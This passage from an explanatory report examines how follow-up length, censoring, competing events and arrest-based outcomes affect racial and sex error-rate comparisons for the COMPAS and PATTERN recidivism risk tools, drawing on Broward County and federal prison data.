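Kamarudin and colleagues describe a flaw in the simpler of Heagerty and colleagues' two estimators, which divides results from separate curves for flagged and unflagged people by a result from a single curve for everyone. For the ten people above, the single curve ends at 66.7%, and the method estimates that 30% of the people not rearrested were flagged and 60% were unflagged, which adds up to only 90%. The second estimator avoids this problem by calculating each person's chance of rearrest from people with similar scores. It also works when records end earlier at some scores than at others.

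### When lost records distort a comparison

Censoring does little harm when it is unrelated to risk. If people leave prison on different dates but the study ends on the same date for everyone, weighting or a Kaplan-Meier curve can usually correct for the unequal follow-up, as long as people released earlier and later are alike.

Dropping the incomplete records is riskier. Within a group, it leaves the FPR correct only if flagged and unflagged people who would not have been rearrested are equally likely to be lost to follow-up. The FNR can be wrong even then, because someone who would be rearrested in month 20 has more time to be lost before the arrest than someone who would be rearrested in month 2. The arrests that remain in the data are therefore disproportionately early ones, as *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* explains for event times in general.

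The invented groups A and B from the previous section show how this affects a comparison. Suppose that, in each group, a random half of the people not rearrested by one year then disappear from the records, and the evaluator drops them. At three years, the FPRs stay at 26.5% and 21.5%, but the FNR gap shrinks from 5.5 percentage points to 3.6. The base rate rises from 32% to 46% in A and from 35% to 43.5% in B, so A wrongly appears to have more recidivism than B. ProPublica made a related mistake in its COMPAS data by keeping some people with early arrests while leaving out comparable people with none.

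Returns to custody for rule violations are harder to handle because they are unlikely to be random. Agencies often supervise flagged people more closely, which gives them more rules to break and more chances of being caught. Suppose a group has 100 flagged and 300 unflagged people who would have gone two years without an arrest, for a false positive rate (FPR) of 25%. If 40 of the flagged people return to custody and the evaluator drops them, the FPR falls to 60 of 360, or 16.7%. A second group with the same true FPR and no returns to custody would then appear to have a higher FPR than the first.

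Weighting corrects this only if the people sent back would have been rearrested at the same rate as similar people who stayed out. *Who Gets a Second Chance?* (Rose, 2021) provides evidence that this assumption can hold better for one racial group than for another. The study uses a 2011 reform in North Carolina that limited prison for probationers who broke technical rules, such as those on fees or drug use. The share of probationers imprisoned for such violations in their first year fell by 5.3 percentage points from 15%, and the share arrested rose by 2 points. Rose infers that police arrested about 37% of the people the reform kept out of prison. The figure was 56% for nonblack probationers but 31% for Black probationers, which was close to the average arrest rate for Black probationers overall.

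Before the reform, then, rule violations were a sign of unusually high risk among nonblack probationers, but hardly so among Black probationers. Standard weights would be roughly right for Black probationers. They would understate rearrest among nonblack probationers, unless the risk score already captured the difference, and so make the gap in base rates look too wide. Rose also estimates that, among people who would not have been rearrested within three years, Black probationers were about 60% more likely than comparable nonblack ones to be imprisoned for breaking rules. An evaluator who drops people imprisoned for this reason therefore loses some people whom an FPR should count.

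### Deaths and other competing events

Death is a competing event because it rules out later rearrest, whereas a person whose record ends because the study closed may still be rearrested. An evaluator who treats death as censoring estimates how many people would be rearrested if nobody died.

The alternative is the cumulative incidence of rearrest, which is the share of people rearrested by *t* before any competing event. Suppose 20 of 100 people return to custody for rule violations in the first six months, and police arrest 40 of the remaining 80 in the next six. The cumulative incidence at one year is 40%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of rearrest is 50% if the 20 returns are treated as censoring, because it assumes that half of those people would also have been arrested.

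A parole board that wants to know how many releases will end in a new arrest, given how supervision works in practice, needs the 40% figure. A researcher who wants to know how people would behave if they stayed in the community needs something like the 50% figure, though the assumption behind it may fail, as it did in North Carolina. The choice of figure also affects the FPR. If persons 2 and 3 had died in month 9, they would count as never rearrested, and the right FPR for the ten people would be 42.9%. Han and colleagues analyze returns to custody both ways in Florida court records, which are discussed later.

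Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, work out how large the mistake is when a model treats competing events as censoring. Let *T*ᵣ be the time at which the event of interest would happen if nothing prevented it. The mistaken estimate is P(*T*ᵣ < *t*), while the correct one counts only cases in which no competing event came first. As a fraction of the mistaken estimate, the excess is therefore:

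P(a competing event comes first | *T*ᵣ < *t*)

In the example above, 50 people would have been arrested and 10 of them went back to custody first, so the excess is 10 of 50, or 20%. The excess is never negative, so the mistake can only overstate risk, and it does so more for whichever group has the larger share of would-be arrests preceded by a return to custody. The proof takes P(*T*ᵣ < *t*) as given, but in practice a model recovers it only if the competing event is unrelated to the event of interest among people with the same characteristics.

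Jeanselme and colleagues then simulated 25 populations of 30,000 people, each with two groups and two competing events. They fitted a standard statistical model and three kinds of neural network, with and without treating the competing event separately. The overstatement and the gap between groups both closely matched the formula, and the more flexible models did not remove them.

The real data came from the Framingham Heart Study, which followed 4,434 patients for more than 20 years. The event of interest was cardiovascular disease, and the competing event was death from another cause, which occurred in 18.9% of men and 16.8% of women. Under a US guideline that recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs at a ten-year risk of 10%, accounting properly for death as a competing event spared 1.8% of the population unnecessary treatment, while another 0.2% missed treatment they needed. The overtreatment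 caused by failing to do this was 3.5 times larger for men than for women.

This evidence is weaker than the proof. The difference in deaths between men and women was not statistically significant. The model's risk estimates for patients over 50 improved most at one year and barely at ten, although the simulations had suggested that they might improve more at longer horizons.

The algebra applies to recidivism because it works for any event that another event can prevent, but the Framingham numbers don't carry over. The Framingham participants were about 50 on average when the study began. Young people leaving prison die less often than those participants did, and they return to custody far more often than they die. The consequences also depend on how the agency uses the model. In the heart data, handling deaths correctly changed the estimated probabilities more than the ranking of patients.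 A tool that flags everyone above a 50% risk could therefore flag too many members of a group that often returns to custody, while a tool that flags the top three deciles might change much less.

### Arrest as a measure of offending

Even complete records would show only arrests, not all reoffending. Lum and Shah (2019), in *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, imagine a city where half of Black defendants and half of white defendants reoffend, but police arrest all of the Black reoffenders and only half of the white ones. A tool that predicts rearrest perfectly would meet equalized odds because it would make no errors in predicting rearrest for either group. Yet it would flag Black defendants at twice the rate of white defendants and miss half of the white defendants who reoffend.

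Longer follow-up can magnify the effect of differences in policing. Suppose two groups behave identically, but each month police arrest 2% of the remaining members of one group and 3% of the remaining members of the other.

| | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested at 2% a month | 21.5% | 38.4% | 51.7% |
| Rearrested at 3% a month | 30.6% | 51.9% | 66.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.1 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
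| Ratio of the odds of rearrest | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The gap in base rates peaks at about 40 months and then narrows as police arrest nearly everyone, but the odds ratio keeps growing. Chouldechova's equation implies that a tool with the same PPV and FNR in both groups would need an FPR 1.6 times as high in the second group at one year and 1.9 times as high at three years, even though the groups' conduct never differed.

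There is good reason to suspect unequal enforcement for some offenses. The New York tool's developers used data on people arrested in early 2009, when police were stopping and frisking large numbers of people, a practice that a federal court later found discriminatory. Drug crimes made up about 30% of the felony arrests and weapons possession another 9%. In Manhattan, Lum and Shah count 4.51 felony drug arrests per 1,000 Black residents and 0.29 per 1,000 white residents. They acknowledge that differences in drug activity could explain part of this gap, and arrest data alone cannot show how much.

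For violent crime, the evidence suggests the opposite. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

| Offense | Led to arrest, white offender | Led to arrest, Black offender |
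|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference reflects where people live. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders were Black and 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of the offenders were Black and 54% of simple assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The study excludes unreported crimes, and some arrests may have been of the wrong person, but it still undermines the common assumption that violent arrests are a neutral measure. If police solve fewer robberies in mostly Black cities, evaluating a tool on violent rearrest will miss more reoffending by Black people than by white people.

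No choice of horizon avoids this problem. A short horizon gives the effects of unequal enforcement less time to build up, but the 3% group in the example above still has 1.5 times as many arrests in the first month. A long horizon gives police more time to catch people who keep offending, but it also includes more mistaken arrests and more arrests for minor offenses that police pursue unevenly. The direction of the bias depends on the mix of offenses, which can change with time since release.

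An evaluator can calculate how much undetected crime could change the FPR. In the first section's example, the agency had flagged 180 of the 600 people not rearrested within two years, for an FPR of 30%. Suppose 100 of those 600 had reoffended without being caught. The FPR for reoffending would be 16% (80 of 500) if the agency had flagged all 100, and 36% (180 of 500) if it had flagged none of them. Two groups with the same recorded FPR could therefore have FPRs for reoffending that differ by 20 percentage points.

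*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for several fairness criteria and applies it to COMPAS and a Pennsylvania sentencing tool. The results are reliable only if the evaluator sets realistic limits on undetected crime. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) discusses a COMPAS analysis that assumes everyone with a new offense on record did reoffend, and warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security.

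### Too few arrests to compare

Restricting the outcome to violent arrests, or the follow-up to a few months, also leaves fewer people who count as rearrested, which makes the FNR estimate less precise. With *n* such people, its standard error is approximately √(FNR × (1 − FNR)/*n*), and a 95% margin of error is about twice that.

Suppose two groups have 500 people each and a true FNR of 30%. If police rearrest 4% of each group within three months, each FNR is estimated from 20 people, and the margin of error on the difference between them is about 28 percentage points. If police rearrest 40% within three years, each FNR is estimated from 200 people, and the margin falls to 9 points. The FPR estimates become less precise over the same period, but the change is smaller because the number of people not rearrested in each group only falls from 480 to 300.

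Dividing people by both race and risk level can leave small groups even in a large data set. Han and colleagues had records on 8,690 Florida defendants, but only 396 were white and rated high risk by COMPAS, and 147 of those were rearrested. They advise following people well beyond the first six months, because shorter studies may lack the statistical power to detect a real disparity. An early finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

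Weighting for lost records makes the error rate more uncertain because the estimate then depends heavily on a few people. In the ten-person example above, if police had not arrested person 4, the weighted FPR would have been 4 of 8, or 50%, instead of 33.3%.

Evaluators usually measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap, in which they redraw the sample at random many times and recalculate the result. To test whether a gap changes between one year and three, they should redraw people, keeping each person's data for both horizons together, and recompute both gaps each time. Most people appear in both estimates, so treating the estimates as if they came from separate samples would give the wrong margin of error for the change.

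## Court records from Broward County: the COMPAS studies

The best-known figures on racial error rates in risk assessment come from one Florida county and one follow-up horizon, two years. ProPublica journalists collected the records in 2016, and researchers have since reanalyzed them, with results that seem to contradict each other. The disagreement is partly about what fairness means and partly the result of a mistake about follow-up that went unnoticed for three years.

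### ProPublica's two-year count

Larson and colleagues obtained COMPAS scores from the Broward County Sheriff's Office for all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release at that stage. They looked up each person's criminal record through April 1, 2016, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

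The journalists counted a new offense if it led to a jail booking and came after the offense that had prompted the score. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing court. They chose a two-year follow-up, the only horizon in their error-rate tables, because Northpointe's guide gives that period for the general scale and because most federal prisoners who reoffend do so within two years of release.

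For those tables, they meant to exclude everyone with less than two years of records, which left 7,214 people. They counted a score of 5 or more, a medium or high rating, as a flag. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants, for FPRs of 44.8% and 23.5%. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 532 of 1,901 Black defendants and 461 of 966 white defendants as low risk, for FNRs of 28.0% and 47.7%. The violence scale had a similar pattern, with FPRs of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

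The journalists also briefly compared women and men. Using Kaplan-Meier estimates, they found that 47.5% of women rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique that defended COMPAS mainly on the basis of predictive parity, meaning that flagged defendants should have about the same chance of rearrest in every group. In ProPublica's tables, the PPV was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. It also said these error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. A judge at a bail hearing knows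 the score but not who will be arrested later, so the judge can act on a PPV more directly than on an FPR.

Chouldechova's equation supports Northpointe on the arithmetic, because groups with base rates of 51% and 39% cannot have both equal PPVs and equal error rates. The equation does not determine which equality a court should prefer. In a general reply, ProPublica argued for the defendant's side. COMPAS had flagged more Black defendants than police arrested again (59% versus 51%), but fewer white defendants than police arrested again (35% versus 39%).

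The same reply misdescribes the false positive rate. It states that 45% of "higher risk" Black defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are the percentages of defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS had flagged as higher risk. Among the defendants COMPAS flagged, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so white defendants fared slightly worse on the measure the reply describes.

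A second document, ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, responds to the company's objections one by one. It answers the charge that the journalists had ignored base rates by citing the likelihood ratio, (1 − FNR)/FPR, which is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of rearrest. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. From this, ProPublica concluded that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. But its own PPVs show that flagged white defendants were slightly less likely to be rearrested than flagged Black defendants, because their starting odds were lower, even though a flag raised those odds by a larger factor.

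ProPublica had a better answer to Northpointe's complaint that combining the medium and high ratings inflated the FPR. Combining them does raise the rate, but when the journalists counted only high ratings as flags, the FPRs were 16% and 5%, so the ratio between the groups grew from about two to about three.

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had used different sets of people for different analyses and that the results varied between them. ProPublica replied that a yes-or-no comparison at two years requires two full years of records for each person, while a Cox model, which estimates how the rate of rearrest differs between groups over time, can include people with shorter records. This is correct in principle, but neither side noticed that the two-year file also contained people who had not been followed for two years.

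### A cutoff for some people and not for others

The records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the people in the two-year file by score date and found 998 who were scored after April 1, 2014, all of whom had a new arrest. ProPublica had kept anyone with two years of follow-up and anyone arrested again within two years, however recent the score. If two men were scored in September 2014 and police arrested only one of them again, ProPublica kept him in the file and dropped the other.

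Without those 998 people, the two-year base rate falls from 45.1% (3,251 of 7,214) to 36.2% (2,253 of 6,216). Barenstein checked this against a Kaplan-Meier curve for 10,331 defendants, including those with short records, and found a two-year rate of 34%.

| | Black, original file | Black, corrected | White, original file | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
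| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The false positive rate could not change, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest, and all 998 were rearrested. The false negative rate, which is calculated from rearrested people, hardly changed because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the 998, almost the same as the 63% it had flagged among the other rearrested people.

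That similarity was partly luck. Someone scored in December 2014 could enter the file only through an arrest within about 16 months, so the mistake added early arrests. If COMPAS had been much better at predicting early arrests than late ones, the extra people would have made its FNR look too low.

The mistake raised the number of flagged people with a new arrest from 1,412 to 2,035 but left the number without one at 1,282, so the overall PPV rose from 52% to 61%. In Chouldechova's equation, the inflated base rate and PPV almost exactly cancel, so the FPR barely changes.

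ProPublica's central finding still holds after the correction. Northpointe's defense is somewhat weaker, because the PPV gap between Black and white defendants grows from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points, or from 1.9 to about 2.7 times its standard error. The PPV gap is still far smaller than the 21-point gap in each error rate.

The corrected file still disproportionately omits people who served time for their original offense, because ProPublica required two years outside jail or prison only for people without a new arrest. Barenstein found that an earlier cutoff, in mid-January 2014, would largely avoid this problem and give almost the same base rate, 36.3%. It is also unclear what the records contain for people who died or left Florida.

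Researchers still use the uncorrected data. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), a paper on classifiers that can decline to make a prediction, follows ProPublica's screening rules and uses data on 6,172 people, of whom 2,809 (45.5%) have a new arrest. Using the uncorrected data affects error rates less than it affects quantities that depend on the base rate, such as PPV and predicted probabilities. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) relays advice to stop using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods, because results taken out of context can mislead the debate on criminal justice.

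### Women and men

In *Fairness by Gender*, Downey repeated ProPublica's analysis for women and men, using the original two-year file, and found the reverse of the pattern for race.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47.3% | 35.7% |
| FPR | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| FNR | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| PPV | 63.5% | 51.3% |

COMPAS treated men and women almost equally by ProPublica's standard but not by Northpointe's, since a flagged woman was much less likely than a flagged man to be arrested again. At every score, women were less likely than men to be arrested again, and Downey estimates that women scored one or two points higher than men with the same actual risk.

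The odds of rearrest were about 1.6 times as high for men as for women, and about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, so the size of the base-rate difference does not explain the contrast between sex and race. Under Chouldechova's equation, a difference that large has to appear in the PPVs or the error rates. For race it appeared mainly in the error rates, and for sex almost entirely in the PPVs.

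Downey also calculated that equal predictive values for men and women would require cutoffs of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The FPR would then be 39% for men and 9% for women, and the FNR would be 31% for men and 74% for women. Judges would detain fewer low-risk women, but the tool would miss about three-quarters of the women who were later arrested.

These figures include the 998 people added by mistake, who were 816 men and 182 women by Barenstein's counts. Without them, the base rates are 38.7% for men and 26.1% for women. If the FNRs stayed the same, the PPVs would be about 55% for men and 40% for women. The mistake also explains why ProPublica's Kaplan-Meier estimate for women rated high, 47.5%, was lower than the 51.3% in Downey's table for women rated medium *or* high. The Kaplan-Meier analysis handled people with short records properly and so avoided most of the inflation.

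### Comparing arrest dates at the same rating

All of these results use a yes-or-no outcome at two years. Han and colleagues instead compared when the arrests happened. They followed each Black or white defendant from the start of their first period out of custody until a new arrest, a return to custody without a new offense, or the end of the records. Of the 8,690 defendants, 2,410 had a new arrest. Half of the defendants had at least 27 months between release and the end of the records, and nobody had more than 39.

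Their question was whether Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS rating go without a new arrest for equally long. They tested each of the three ratings separately, in six steps:

1. On every day with an arrest, work out how many of that day's arrests would be of white defendants if race made no difference. For example, if 1,000 white and 800 Black defendants are still being followed and police arrest nine people, the expected number of white arrests is five.
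2. Subtract the expected number from the actual number. If three of the nine were white, the day contributes −2. Add up these differences from release to day *t*, and divide the total by its standard error. The result, *z*(*t*), is called the log-rank statistic.
3. Repeat this for every day of follow-up and record the largest value of *z*(*t*), ignoring its sign.
4. Shuffle the race labels at random among people with the same rating, and find the largest value again. Do this 2,000 times. Shuffling removes any link between race and arrest dates, so these 2,000 values show how large a gap can arise by chance.
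5. Calculate the p-value as the share of all 2,001 values, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.
6. Find the level that the largest value exceeds in only 5% of cases when race makes no difference. The first day on which the real *z*(*t*) passes it is the "detectability onset".

Using the largest value guards against false positives, because an analyst who ran an ordinary test on each day would have hundreds of chances to find a statistically significant gap by luck. Han and colleagues counted a single day's gap only if its p-value was below about 0.0047, rather than the usual 0.05.

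| COMPAS rating | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 492 of 2,179 (22.6%) | 409 of 2,362 (17.3%) | 0.0005 |
| Medium | 547 of 1,538 (35.6%) | 252 of 799 (31.5%) | 0.41 |
| High | 563 of 1,416 (39.8%) | 147 of 396 (37.1%) | 0.66 |

Among people rated low, none of the 2,000 shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one, so the p-value is 1/2,001, the smallest the test can give. Black defendants were arrested more often and sooner, and the gap first passed the threshold 270 days after release. The gaps at the other two ratings were not significant.

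Han and colleagues then looked for other explanations. The low rating combines scores 1 to 4, and Black defendants with that rating might have had more 4s. When the researchers compared only people with the same score, the gap remained, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.033). Differences in scores within the low range may therefore explain part of the original gap.

They also tested whether errors in the scores could explain the gap. They moved a random 10% of Black defendants from low to medium risk and a random 10% of white defendants from medium to low. They repeated this 100 times, and the gap was significant every time.

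A third check treated return to custody as a competing event. The share of low-rated people with a new arrest was then up to 6.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants, while returns to custody did not differ significantly by race at any rating. In a Cox model that adjusted for further characteristics of the person and the charge, the rate of new arrests among low-rated people who were still free of arrest was about 25% higher for Black defendants (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.43).

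### What happened at nine months

The test cannot show that Black and white defendants' arrest rates began to differ on day 270. Its statistic grows as arrests accumulate, so it would take time to reach the threshold even if the rates had differed by a constant amount from the first day.

The threshold corresponds to a *z*(*t*) of about 2.8. If the rate of new arrests were 1.32 times as high for Black defendants from the day of release, then by a rough calculation *z*(*t*) would on average pass 2.8 only after about 400 arrests. The low-rated group had 901 arrests in the whole study. A county with four times as many defendants would reach 400 arrests much sooner, so its "onset" would come earlier even if people behaved the same way. The 270 days therefore depend on sample size as well as on the defendants' behavior.

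The figure of 1.32 comes from ProPublica's 2016 analysis. Larson and colleagues fitted a Cox model that let the racial gap vary by rating. Its coefficients imply that Black defendants' rate of new arrests was 1.32 times that of white defendants at the low rating, 1.11 times at medium and 1.09 times at high. They noted that Black defendants reoffended at higher rates in every risk category, but this finding received far less attention than the error rates.

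The lack of a significant gap at the medium and high ratings is also only weak evidence that there is no gap. The raw shares in the table differ in the same direction at all three ratings. For people rated high, the margin of error on that difference is about 5.4 points, so a gap as large as the 5.3 points among low-rated people could easily have gone undetected. In ProPublica's model, the differences between the low-risk gap and the other two narrowly missed statistical significance, with p-values of about 0.057. The gap may well be largest among people rated low, but the Broward records are not enough to establish that.

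### What the causal diagram assumes

Han and colleagues conclude that conditions outside the COMPAS score affect how soon people are rearrested. This conclusion depends on a causal diagram they assume at the start. In the diagram, social context is associated with race and can influence the score, the time to rearrest and the time to a return to custody. The score can also influence both times, but race has no direct arrow to either time.

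Context must have a direct effect on at least one of the two times, because Black and white defendants with a low rating have different patterns of arrests. If context had no direct effect on either, the score would be the only remaining link between race and arrest dates, and Black and white defendants with the same rating would have the same pattern.

"Context" here means little more than anything relevant that the score leaves out. Han and colleagues suggest unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release, and cite a field experiment in which encouraging people to use reentry services reduced rearrest, especially among Black participants. They acknowledge that the Broward records contain no such information and that differences in enforcement could also contribute. If police are quicker to arrest a Black man than a white man for the same conduct, perceived race directly affects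 the arrest date, but the diagram has no arrow for this effect.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), another causal study of COMPAS data, estimates the effect of race on the risk score itself and reports a bias of 12% to 19% against Black and Hispanic people, depending on the method. This result and that of Han and colleagues could both be true, because theirs concerns arrests among people with the same score.

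### A higher false positive rate and more arrests at the same rating

The two best-known findings from Broward County seem to conflict. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been flagged, which suggests that COMPAS overstated Black defendants' risk. But among defendants rated low risk, Black defendants had more new arrests than white defendants, which suggests that COMPAS understated Black defendants' risk.

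Barenstein's corrected two-year counts contain both patterns:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low | 1,365 | 1,453 |
| Of these, rearrested | 375 (27.5%) | 314 (21.6%) |
| Flagged | 1,774 | 679 |
| Of these, rearrested | 969 (54.6%) | 330 (48.6%) |
| Not rearrested | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, flagged | 805 (44.8%) | 349 (23.5%) |

The first two percentages in each column concern calibration, and Han and colleagues studied quantities like these. The last percentage is the false positive rate, which depends heavily on how many people in the group received each rating. COMPAS flagged 57% of Black defendants and 32% of white defendants.

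If Black defendants had been rearrested at the same rates as white defendants, 21.6% when rated low and 48.6% when flagged, about 912 of the 1,774 flagged Black defendants and 1,070 of the 1,365 rated low would not have been rearrested. Their false positive rate would have been 46.0%, slightly higher than the actual 44.8%. Black defendants' higher rearrest rates at each rating therefore made the gap in false positive rates a little smaller. The gap came from the difference in the share of each group that COMPAS flagged.

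On the first day of follow-up, the gap in false positive rates between the two groups equaled the gap in their flag rates, 24.7 points. After two years, it was 21.4 points. Between these two points in time, each group's false positive rate changed much more than the gap did.

Changing the scores so that low-rated Black and white defendants had the same rearrest rate would widen the racial gap in false positive rates (FPR). COMPAS would have to move some low-rated Black defendants to a higher rating. If 45% of those moved were later rearrested, it would have to move about 340, and the FPR for Black defendants would rise from 45% to 55%. Han and colleagues call for policies beyond refining the algorithm, and suggest extending reentry support to people rated low, who would otherwise get little.

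## Federal prison data: PATTERN at one, two and three years

The Broward County error rates all come from a single horizon. The National Institute of Justice has published counts for the same people at one, two and three years after release from US federal prison. These counts show how PATTERN's errors change with the follow-up period while its scores and cutoffs stay fixed.

### Four scales and one credit

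PATTERN has separate general and violent recidivism scales for men and women. The general scales count any return to federal custody and any new arrest, including for drunk or drugged driving but not for other traffic offenses. The violent scales count only arrests for violence, including weapons offenses. Each scale adds up points for facts about the person, and cutoffs convert the total into a minimum, low, medium or high rating.

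A hypothetical 35-year-old man has a high school diploma and eight criminal history points, which federal courts use to measure past sentences. He has an untreated drug problem and has not completed any prison programs, but he has no record of violence, escape or misconduct. On the general scale, he gets 21 points for his age and 24 for his criminal history, and loses two for the diploma. His total of 43 is a medium rating. If he completes residential drug treatment, he loses another four points and drops to 39, the top of the low range. A woman with the same profile would score 36 on the women's scale before treatment, which is already a low rating.

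Prisoners with a medium or high rating on either scale do not earn the extra five days of credit a month. They must also petition the warden before any of their credits count toward an earlier transfer or release, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Ratings can change during a sentence. Staff recalculate them at regular program reviews, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026) attributes most changes to age, completed programs and misconduct reports.

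### Who was followed, and when

The August 2024 revalidation covers 40,293 people (35,136 men and 5,157 women) who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. Prisons did not start using PATTERN until January 2020, so two outside consultants calculated the scores retrospectively from prison records. This helps evaluation because the scores could not have influenced anyone's release date or later supervision.

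Everyone in the study has three full years of follow-up, which avoids ProPublica's problem with short records. But the study leaves out people known to have died within three years, whom nobody could have identified on the day of release. It also includes many people who were ineligible for the credits, because the First Step Act excludes people convicted of certain offenses. Only 57% of the men and 88% of the women were eligible.

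The timing of the follow-up is a more serious limitation. The institute warns that the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 may have changed arrest patterns for the next group of releases. But this group's third year of follow-up began in October 2020 at the earliest, so the pandemic affected their records too. Differences between the first and third years may partly reflect changes in policing.

PATTERN ranks people fairly well at every horizon. On the men's general scale, the area under the ROC curve was 0.750 at one year, 0.767 at two and 0.775 at three, using each man's last assessment before release. For women, it was 0.771, 0.772 and 0.776. Across all four scales and three horizons, it ranged from 0.745 to 0.776. The institute thinks a version built on one-year outcomes, instead of three-year ones, would probably predict early recidivism better.

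Scores from the first assessment were less accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.709 for men's general recidivism at one year. They put 58% of men at medium or high risk, compared with 48% at the last assessment. Prisoners earn credits throughout their sentences, so these less accurate early ratings also affect when they are released. The error rates below come from the last assessment, so they may understate the tool's errors.

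PATTERN remains in use, and the First Step Act requires a revalidation every year. But in January 2026 GAO identified the August 2024 report as the most recent, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list of reports under the Act, *AG Reports on FSA*, had no later one. The Justice Department's separate duty to report to Congress each year expired in 2025, and GAO recommended that Congress consider extending it.

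### Men and women at three horizons

The institute reports false positive and false negative rates only at three years. But an appendix gives the number of people with and without recidivism at each risk level for all three horizons, so the one-year and two-year rates can be calculated. The table counts people rated medium or high on the general scale as flagged.

| | Men, one year | Men, two years | Men, three years | Women, one year | Women, two years | Women, three years |
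|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 28.5% | 39.8% | 46.8% | 17.4% | 25.5% | 31.4% |
| FPR | 37.3% | 32.1% | 28.8% | 13.9% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| FNR | 25.2% | 27.9% | 30.2% | 58.3% | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| PPV | 44.4% | 59.8% | 68.0% | 38.7% | 52.2% | 60.6% |

PATTERN wrongly flags men far more often than women, and it misses a much larger share of the women who reoffend or return to custody than of the men who do. Both differences hold at every horizon, but the FPR gap shrinks over time. It falls from 29.3 percentage points on the day of release, when it equals the gap in flag rates, to 23.4 points at one year, 20.1 at two and 18.1 at three. The FNR gap stays between 33 and 34 points throughout.

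The ratio between PATTERN's FPRs for men and women is 2.7 at all three horizons, but the difference in percentage points shrinks. Between the first year and the third, the FPR fell by about 23% in both groups, which takes more percentage points off the higher rate. An evaluator who reports only the difference could therefore conclude that PATTERN treats men and women more equally over a longer period.

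The large gaps exist even though each rating means roughly the same thing for both sexes:

| Rating | Men, one year | Women, one year | Men, three years | Women, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 5.3% | 3.3% | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Low | 15.9% | 17.4% | 31.4% | 33.7% |
| Medium | 35.1% | 33.1% | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| High | 53.9% | 49.2% | 77.5% | 69.7% |

These are the shares of each group with general recidivism. A woman rated medium has almost the same chance of recidivism as a man rated medium, but far fewer women receive that rating. PATTERN flags 48% of men and 19% of women. Most women who reoffend or return to custody come from the large group rated low, which the tool does not flag. Downey found the opposite pattern in Broward County, with similar error rates but unequal PPVs, where COMPAS scored both sexes on one scale.

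The violent scales have an even wider gap. The men's FPR is 42.6% at one year, 40.2% at two and 38.1% at three, compared with 7.2%, 6.7% and 6.6% for women. The FNR is between 19% and 22% for men and between 73% and 76% for women. The women's FNR is imprecise, because only 102 women had a violent arrest within one year and 285 within three. (One of the appendix's one-year counts, for white men rated high on the violent scale, is ten too large, but this changes none of these rates by more than about 0.1 points.)

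None of these figures is the error rate of the credit decision itself, which depends on both scales. The appendix does not give the number of people without recidivism who had a flag on one scale, the other or both, so that rate can only be estimated within limits. For men, the limits depend on the 1,597 who had a flag on the violent scale but not on the general one. The men's FPR for general recidivism under the combined rule would be 37.4% if none of them had a new arrest or return to custody within three years, and 28.8% if all of them did.

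### What happens in each year

Subtracting one horizon's counts from the next gives interval rates for each year.

| | Men, year one | Men, year two | Men, year three | Women, year one | Women, year two | Women, year three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People still clear at the start | 35,136 | 25,136 | 21,149 | 5,157 | 4,260 | 3,843 |
| New recidivists | 10,000 | 3,987 | 2,449 | 897 | 417 | 303 |
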